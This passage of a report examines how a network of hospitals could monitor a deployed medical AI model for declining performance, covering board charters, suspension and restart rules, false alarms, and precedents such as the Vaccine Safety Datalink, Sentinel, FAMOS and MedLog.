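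| When the board meets | Average time from decline to decision | Longest time | Extra missed patients in the longest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within three days of an alarm | 20 days | 20 days | 13 |
| Monthly | 32 days | 47 days | 31 |
| Quarterly | 62 days | 108 days | 71 |
| Twice a year | 108 days | 199 days | 131 |

These figures are based on a detection time of exactly 17 days and a board decision at the first meeting after the alarm. Preparing the report can add to the delay. If the statistician closes the data two weeks before each quarterly meeting and the alarm comes a day later, the longest time grows to about four months.

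Trial boards can already hold extra meetings between scheduled ones. The FDA's guidance provides for them when a safety problem may be emerging, by telephone if necessary, and CTTI says a board may call one without telling the sponsor. CTTI also wants the statisticians to receive data on a regular schedule instead of only before planned meetings. For a network, the charter should require a special meeting after every alarm, so that nobody has to decide whether the alarm is serious enough. Quarterly meetings would still be useful for slower matters, such as missing data or an outdated reference.

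### A charter for the network

Members should come from outside the ten hospitals, because staff who use the model are in the same position as doctors who enrol patients in a trial. The board would need clinicians who treat the disease, a statistician who knows sequential tests, someone who understands hospital data systems, and perhaps an older patient or a relative of one. The hospitals could share the cost so the vendor doesn't pay for its own oversight.

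The coordinator's statistician would know which hospital produced each result. Reports to the board would label the hospitals A to J, with the key sent separately, and each hospital would know its own letter. The vendor would attend the open session to explain recent updates and known faults. The vendor would receive the network's results by subgroup and would learn a hospital's name only when it had to help repair a fault there.

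Such a charter would also have to specify what starts a review and what happens before the board meets. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for prostate biopsies, suggests triggers such as a rise in missed cases, repeated quality-control failures, and a decline in performance after a change of scanner, stain or model version. The table adapts these triggers to the network.

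| Trigger | Immediate step | Next decision |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital's chart for a subgroup signals | That hospital has clinicians check all unflagged patients in the subgroup | Its clinical owner, within a week, with a report to the board |
| The network's chart for a subgroup signals | All ten hospitals do the same | The board, within three days |
| The model fails across most subgroups, or may have contributed to a death | The affected hospitals suspend the model | The board, within three days |
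| The vendor issues an update | Two hospitals install it first | The board, after an agreed number of cases |

These triggers are a sketch, and nobody has tested them. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, says researchers still have to settle which measures should trigger action.

The board's immediate step for a subgroup is to restrict how the model is used without suspending it. When the model misses 30 of 100 sick patients over 80, it still flags the other 70, and switching it off could lose some of those diagnoses. The danger comes from trusting the model when it raises no flag, so under the restriction hospitals also check the patients it doesn't flag. If one patient in ten over 80 has the disease and specificity is 90%, the model leaves 840 of the network's 1,000 patients over 80 unflagged each month. Checking all of them adds about three patients a day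 at each hospital. If the hospitals can't manage that, or if the model's flags have become unreliable too, the board can suspend the model for patients over 80 and leave it on for everyone else.

The charter must also settle whether the hospitals have to obey the board. A trial board advises one sponsor, but the network has ten hospitals and a vendor, each with its own responsibilities. In a trial, one board makes recommendations for the whole trial, while a separate ethics committee at each site can act to protect its own patients. Similarly, any hospital in the network should be free to suspend the model immediately without asking the board. The hospitals could also agree that the board's restrictions apply by default, and that a hospital that wants to opt out must give its reasons in writing to the board and the regulator. This would give the board more authority than a trial board has,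 but each hospital would remain responsible for its patients. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* recommends dividing monitoring duties explicitly between provider and user through purchasing and governance arrangements. Hospitals could also use their purchasing contracts to require the vendor to supply version histories and accept a suspension.

### Who may restart the model

Stopping the model should be easier than restarting it. A hospital's clinical owner alone could suspend it, but a restart would need the board's approval. The vendor would correct the fault and explain it to the board, but would have no vote.

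During a suspension, the corrected model can run silently on new patients, as Google's system did in the London screening trial. This gives the board new evidence without exposing anyone to the model's mistakes or letting its alerts change the outcomes used to judge it. The board can use Wald's test to decide whether the correction has worked. If the test compares miss rates of 0.10 and 0.20, with about a 5% chance of either kind of error, a sound model would pass after about 80 positive cases on average. The network would collect these in 24 days and then have to wait for the last outcomes.

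A single hospital would need eight months to collect 80 positive patients over the age of 80. It could instead run the corrected model on stored records, leaving out the cases the vendor used to find and correct the fault. If the model passes, the board could allow a restart with clinicians still checking the unflagged patients, then end those checks once new results are good enough.

If the board finds no fault, it should still record why it lifted the restriction, so that anyone reviewing a second alarm soon afterwards knows what the first review examined.

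### Cost, false alarms, liability and the loss of a useful model

Duke-Margolis (2024), a health policy institute, studied six US health systems that had set up AI governance and found the work resource-intensive at all of them. The FDA advises sponsors to use monitoring boards only for trials that need them, because boards add cost and complexity. The protocol in *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Screening for Patients With Diabetic Retinopathy and Age-Related Macular Degeneration* has no independent board because the trial is low-risk and nobody will use the software's output for diagnosis. Networks can also limit boards to the models that need them. IHI, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes organisations that sort their AI tools by risk and monitor the riskier ones more closely. One board could also oversee several models at all ten hospitals, which would help the small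 hospitals that can't afford their own experts.

False alarms are a more serious problem, because a board that meets over them several times a year will start to treat alarms as routine. Suppose the network runs 50 charts, one for each of five subgroups at each hospital, with ten positive cases a month on each chart. At the threshold of 7, the board could expect a false alarm about once every six or seven years if every reference miss rate were exactly right. If the true rates were 13% instead of 10%, false alarms could come every four months or more often. The network can therefore prevent much of this alarm fatigue by collecting enough reference data before monitoring starts. Requiring stronger evidence for suspension than for a special meeting also limits the harm from each false alarm.

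Hospitals may worry that a written record of an alarm will count against them in court if a patient is later harmed, and until they have legal protection, that fear could discourage full reporting. Joyce and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider such protection for hospitals that share information about AI safety. The counterargument is that hospitals already have ethical and legal obligations to identify and manage risks to patients, so choosing not to look for problems would be hard to defend. A hospital that followed a charter agreed in advance could at least show how it reached its decision. Board members would also need legal protection, especially if they could order restrictions instead of only recommending them.

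The hardest objection is that stopping a useful model can harm patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish breast screening trial in which radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 under standard reading, among the first 80,033 participants. The difference was just short of statistical significance at that stage (p = 0.052). If the difference is real, suspending the AI while 10,000 women were screened would mean finding about ten fewer cancers. This is a reason to keep restrictions narrow and reviews quick, and to measure in advance how well clinicians do without the model, so that the board doesn't have to guess in an emergency.

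The loss from suspending a model may also grow the longer the model is in use. Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and a hospital might no longer have the staff to do the work by hand. Joyce and colleagues recommend preparing a substitute procedure before deployment. Hospitals should also practise it periodically, because a board will hesitate to suspend a model if nobody knows whether the staff can manage without it.

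## Monitoring networks in practice

The longest-running network that monitors a medical product using summaries from each site covers vaccines, not AI. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started the Vaccine Safety Datalink in 1990 with four health maintenance organisations, which insure patients and provide their care. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* lists 13 member sites, 11 of which supply health records.

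### What the vaccine network sends each week

Each site keeps its records behind its own firewall. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, explains that a coordinating centre sends program code to the sites, which run it and return only the data needed to answer the question. For routine monitoring, each site produces a weekly dataset of five to ten variables, including the number of people vaccinated that week and the number who had each listed outcome, by age and sex. These datasets are almost the same as the site summaries in the invented network, but they count side effects instead of missed cases.

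Davis, who helped develop the weekly system, thinks keeping the dataset small was essential to getting it from every site on time. Researchers who see a signal want to break it down by ethnicity, other illnesses and so on, but if they add every breakdown to the weekly data, costs rise and the monitoring suffers. A network that monitors AI has to include some subgroups from the start, or it will miss a decline in one of them. It can follow Davis's advice by keeping the list of subgroups short and requesting other breakdowns only after an alarm.

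In early tests of the system on past data, an older whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, contrary to earlier trials. Recorded seizure rates had been rising at the sites, most likely because the health plans had begun to collect more complete data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse. The expected difference appeared once the team adjusted for the trend. Similarly, if a hospital starts to follow up its patients more thoroughly, it will find more of the cases an AI model missed, and the model's performance will seem to have declined.

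Wald's sequential test could also give contradictory results. For one new childhood vaccine, it raised an alarm when designed to detect a doubled risk but indicated no increase when designed to detect a 20% rise. This problem led Martin Kulldorff to develop maxSPRT.

### A signal after 43,000 doses

In 2005 the FDA licensed MMRV, a single vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. The next year the federal advisory committee on vaccines recommended it over separate injections of the measles-mumps-rubella and chickenpox vaccines. From 2007 the Datalink checked every week for six possible side effects. For seizures, it used maxSPRT to compare the number of cases within 42 days of vaccination with the number expected from earlier years. The team set the limit to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over several years of weekly tests.

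After about 43,000 doses, the data suggested roughly twice the usual risk of febrile seizures (convulsions brought on by fever) 7 to 10 days after vaccination. Klein, Fireman and colleagues reported the signal to the committee in February 2008, and the committee withdrew its preference for the combined vaccine, according to their 2010 paper, *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*.

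This signal came from a small number of cases. At the rates in the team's later analysis, 43,000 children given separate injections would have about 20 seizures in those four days, and the same number given the combined vaccine would have about 40. The difference is about 4.5 standard errors. If the seven participating sites had been equal in size and had worked alone, each would have expected about three seizures and seen about six, a difference of only 1.7 standard errors.

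The team kept monitoring until October 2008. By then it had data on 83,107 children who had received the combined vaccine and 376,354 who had received separate injections. The relative risk of febrile seizure with the combined vaccine was 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.43 to 2.73), which amounts to one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses.

Klein and colleagues also checked whether the excess was real. Staff who did not know which vaccine each child had received reviewed 451 medical charts and confirmed 87% of the recorded cases as febrile seizures, with similar confirmation rates for both vaccines. The main comparison relied partly on children from earlier years, so the team also compared the risk soon after vaccination with the risk several weeks later. This second comparison, which removes most of the differences between earlier and later children, still gave an odds ratio of 1.92.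 An AI network would also need its sites to review charts after an alarm, because only they can do so.

The Datalink has also been useful when its data showed no sign of a problem. After Menactra, a meningitis vaccine, was introduced, doctors and patients reported several cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder. The weekly data showed no increase, and vaccination continued. But few people in the network had yet received the vaccine, so this was weak evidence that it was safe, and investigators concluded that they needed a much larger study.

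### Sentinel and its planned move to central data

The FDA's Sentinel system applies the same approach to drugs and other medical products. It is far larger, with about 138.7 million people currently adding data, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*. Data partners, the organisations that hold the records, convert them to a common format so that each partner can run the same program.

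Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, the partners run each query behind their own firewalls and normally return summaries. When a question requires it, they may send information about individuals, such as the dates on which each patient received a vaccine, without names or other direct identifiers. The operations centre usually gives the FDA the combined results and each partner's results, without naming the partners. The hospitals labelled A to J in the invented network's charter would have the same protection.

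The FDA counts 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016 and reports that they contributed to 12 changes in product labels and one product withdrawal, among other actions. These figures show that the FDA uses the results, but not how much later it would have learned of each problem without Sentinel.

The FDA now plans to give up the distributed design. It has told industry representatives that the next version, Sentinel 3.0, will hold the data on one central platform, and it lists efficiency among its aims. In March 2026 the US health department was still gathering information about companies that could acquire, combine and de-identify the records, according to HHS's *Sentinel 3.0_2026 Updated Market Research* (2026). The plan suggests that running queries at many separate organisations is inefficient enough for a regulator to look for an alternative, but it doesn't mean that summaries failed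 to detect problems. Centralising the data is also not an option for hospitals that cannot share their records.

### FAMOS: three signals at two NHS trusts

The most direct test of this approach on medical AI is an NHS pilot published in September 2026. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring software from the company Newton's Tree, which the team installed at two NHS trusts, which run public hospitals in England. One of the two may instead be a Scottish health board, which does the same job.

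 The authors include hospital staff from Leeds and Glasgow.

The team ran two commercial AI products on stored chest X-rays, 898 at the first site and 564 at the second. Each site processed the images on its own computers, and a central dashboard showed the aggregated results an average of 20 seconds after an image arrived. Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* names Annalise.ai and Qure.ai among the AI companies involved. The exercise was a simulation, so the results did not affect patient care.

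FAMOS tracks how unusual the images are, how often each product reports each finding, and how often human readers agree with the product. It does not use confirmed diagnoses.

| Signal | First site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual images | 78 of 898 flagged | Data no longer available |
| Rate of each reported finding | Four changes signalled | Data no longer available |
| Readers' agreement with the AI | No trend (−0.010 per session, p = 0.72) | Rising (0.074 per session, p = 0.020) |

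The count of 78 unusual images is little use for detecting drift. The team set the limit just above the 90th percentile of those images' own collection, so the same procedure would flag slightly under a tenth of almost any collection. To detect a change, the site would need to set the limit using earlier reference images. The paper reports that 90% of the flagged images had real quality problems, mostly poor positioning, but its breakdown covers 66 of the 78, or 85%. It gives no comparable figure for the unflagged images, so it is unclear how well the method picks out poor images.

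The team monitored the products' outputs with risk-adjusted CUSUM charts, which accounted for each patient's age and sex. The team set the charts to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that a product would report a given finding. One product began to report a type of lung opacity more often and two findings in the aorta less often. The other began to report masses in the middle of the chest more often.

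Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the team did not correct for the number of charts. If the products had covered 40 findings between them, with one chart for upward changes and one for downward changes in each, the 80 charts would produce four false alarms on average, so all four signals could be due to chance. Neither company updated its product during the study, so any real changes probably came from the patients or the images. Without diagnoses, nobody can tell whether those changes made the products less accurate.

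### Rising agreement and missing data

Four readers at each site reviewed 180 X-rays each, in ten sessions over three months. They could accept the AI's output only if they agreed with all of its findings. The coefficient of 0.074 at the second site is the increase in the log-odds of acceptance per session. For a typical reader, this means acceptance rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth.

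The paper acknowledges that its data cannot distinguish justified trust from over-reliance, because nobody established the correct diagnoses. A future study could include X-rays on which the AI is known to be wrong. Over-reliant readers would accept more of these errors as the sessions went on.

The trend itself is also uncertain. No individual reader crossed the control limits, though one moved towards the upper limit and another agreed with the AI less and less. The two sites' coefficients differ by about two standard errors. Readers at the first site were experienced radiographers with time set aside for the task, while those at the second were trainee radiologists who fitted it around their clinical duties.

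The pilot's most useful lesson may come from its missing data. The software kept the raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the team extracted the second site's data after that limit had passed. Sentinel's operations centre keeps its analysis results for at least three years after a project ends. In the invented network, one hospital's chart for patients over 80 takes 5.6 months to signal, so with a 30-day limit the data from the start of the decline would be gone before anyone knew to look for them. The team recommends longer retention and automatic archiving.

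FAMOS shows that two sites can run the same monitoring software on two companies' products without sharing images. Nobody introduced a known fault, so the study could not measure how quickly the software detects faults or how many it misses. Some of the paper's authors work for Newton's Tree, which sells the platform, including its chief executive, Haris Shuaib. He writes in the Leeds article that clinicians at one site accepted AI outputs "without sufficient scrutiny", but the paper does not support that conclusion.

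### MedLog: a common record of each use

Sentinel can send one program to every partner because they all store their data in the same format. MedLog, the standard log entry proposed by Noori and colleagues, could make the same approach possible for monitoring AI models. Each entry has nine fields: a header, the model and its version, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any feedback. A hospital can add the outcome once it is known.

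The team tried MedLog in four places, each with a different model. At an intensive care unit in Bern, the BEACON model warned of circulatory and respiratory failure. In the logs for 212 admissions, 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated, so the unit stopped sending them.

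The logs also revealed a more dangerous fault. Among patients who would deteriorate within eight hours, BEACON's average risk estimate was 0.18 when their latest blood test was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a recent test as a sign that doctors were worried. Its developers had looked for this effect before deployment and found it minor, but they had excluded the periods with missing measurements, where it was strongest. Because the fault was there from the start, a chart that compared the model only with its own past would not have shown it.

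Noori and colleagues also ran a CUSUM on the difference in BEACON's AUC between men and women. The CUSUM briefly rose to 0.231, above its warning limit of 0.225, then fell. They attribute the spike to small numbers of patients. The limit was unreliable because they had estimated normal variation from only two 18-day periods.

In New York, the model that predicts missed appointments predicted that 31.7% of evening appointments would be missed, but patients missed 58.5%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the records, far too few to affect the overall figures. The model's AUC also fell by up to 0.084 from its normal 0.646 during severe weather. A chart could signal this drop, even though it would be a temporary disturbance and not performance drift.

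The other two trials were small. In Ho Chi Minh City, a tetanus model kept raising alerts while patients were recovering, but only 15 patients took part. In San Diego, a language model that extracts information for sepsis reports showed no sign of drift in three months. Each of the four trials took place within a single hospital or health system. Combining MedLog entries across institutions remains a proposal.

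### Dashboards and local audits

Vanderbilt University's monitoring system is at an earlier stage of evaluation. Its designers held nine sessions with clinicians, managers and technical staff, built a working version, and interviewed eight people about it. They learned, for example, that users want a summary of all models that expands into a page for each one. This design study did not test whether the dashboards help people notice a decline sooner.

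Most hospitals have no such platform. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting*, guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists (2026), sets out a simpler routine for UK departments. Each department puts someone in charge of monitoring, lists its AI products, compares samples of their output with a reference standard, and tracks how often staff disagree with the AI. Hospitals can also use the college's national registry to find others with the same product and compare audit results, forming an informal network with no coordinator to add up the counts.

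One of the college's case studies concerns an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT scans. Staff noticed discrepancies soon after the update and compared the old and new versions on the same scans. Nodule counts differed in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up plan. The comparison let staff isolate the effect of the update without waiting for outcomes, but it did not establish which version was right.

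The guidance describes a hypothetical AI tool that moves urgent head scans to the front of the queue but is not approved for children. A child with a brain bleed waits several hours because staff assume the tool has checked the scan. The department then keeps using the tool for adults and moves every child's head scan to the front. The invented network's board would use the same kind of narrow restriction.

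The guidance leaves sample sizes and alarm limits to each department. It suggests, for example, that an audit showing a rise in disagreement over collapsed lungs from 3% to 8% could prompt a review. With 100 cases in each audit, that rise would be only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 400 cases, it would be about 3.1. A small department would need to combine its audits with those of other hospitals to distinguish a real change from chance.

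### Who has to monitor

Device laws in the United States, Great Britain and the European Union put most of the responsibility on the manufacturer.

| Place | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reports deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions; carries out further surveillance if the FDA orders it | Reports deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused |
| Great Britain | Monitors the device throughout its lifetime | Keeps an inventory of software that helps to interpret X-rays and similar scans |
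| European Union | Monitors the device throughout its lifetime; the AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems | Will have to monitor high-risk AI systems in use and report risks, under the AI Act |

Hospitals have no general duty under US federal rules to measure how well their AI models perform. Some software that only supports a clinician's decision is not legally a medical device, so the manufacturer's reporting duties may not apply either.

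In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists distinguishes the manufacturer's legal duty from the local monitoring that departments are responsible for. NHS organisations must also follow a standard on the clinical risks of IT systems, which the college interprets as making them responsible for checking that suppliers monitor their products. The college suggests asking each supplier whether it collects incident reports from all its sites and shares them with customers.

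The EU's AI Act will make hospitals' role more explicit by requiring them to monitor high-risk systems according to the provider's instructions, and to suspend use and inform the provider if they find a serious risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers must still monitor their products under the EU's existing medical device rules.

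None of these rules requires hospitals that use the same model to combine their results. The United States may be moving in that direction. On November 18, 2026, Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to take part and wants to measure performance over time.

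Schabacker did not disclose the contract's value, its timetable or the names of any hospitals. It is also unclear which measures the hospitals would use and whether they would send records or only summaries. Separately, ECRI now accepts reports of AI problems through its existing network for reporting device problems, and has begun to receive them. These reports can reveal a striking failure, but they do not include the number of patients on whom the model worked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide who may switch a tool off and who may bring it back before they introduce it.

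### Evidence of earlier detection and less harm

The best evidence that a network can detect harm early comes from vaccines. In late 1998, US doctors began giving infants a rotavirus vaccine called RotaShield. By July 1999, voluntary reports suggested that it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction, and more than 500,000 infants had received at least one dose before the manufacturer withdrew it. The Datalink's researchers later reanalyzed their historical records as if the data had arrived weekly. Davis reports that this analysis identified the problem fairly easily, but does not say how many weeks it would have saved.

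The MMRV signal is stronger evidence because it led to a decision. If a million children received separate injections instead of the combined vaccine, about 430 fewer would have a febrile seizure. But trials before licensing had found more fevers with the combined vaccine, and another study later found more seizures. Doctors would probably have learned of the risk eventually without the signal, and Klein and colleagues did not estimate how much later.

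These results only partly carry over to AI, because a deployed model may change without warning and usually has no comparison group.

The evidence on monitoring AI itself is mostly about feasibility. FAMOS ran at two sites, and MedLog uncovered real faults, one of which led a hospital to change its alarms. Neither project measured whether monitoring across sites detected declines sooner than staff would have, or whether it reduced harm to patients. Bern is running a randomised trial of BEACON's alerts that will measure deaths and organ failure, but the trial does not test the monitoring.

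A trial that assigned monitoring to hospitals at random would need to be very large. If one hospital in ten had a serious decline each year, there would be only about two declines a year in each group of 20 hospitals. Replaying past data, as the Datalink did, would be much cheaper. Researchers could take stored predictions and outcomes from hospitals where a model is known to have declined, feed them to the charts week by week, and compare the date of the alarm with the date staff noticed the problem. They would also have to replay periods without a decline to count the false alarms.
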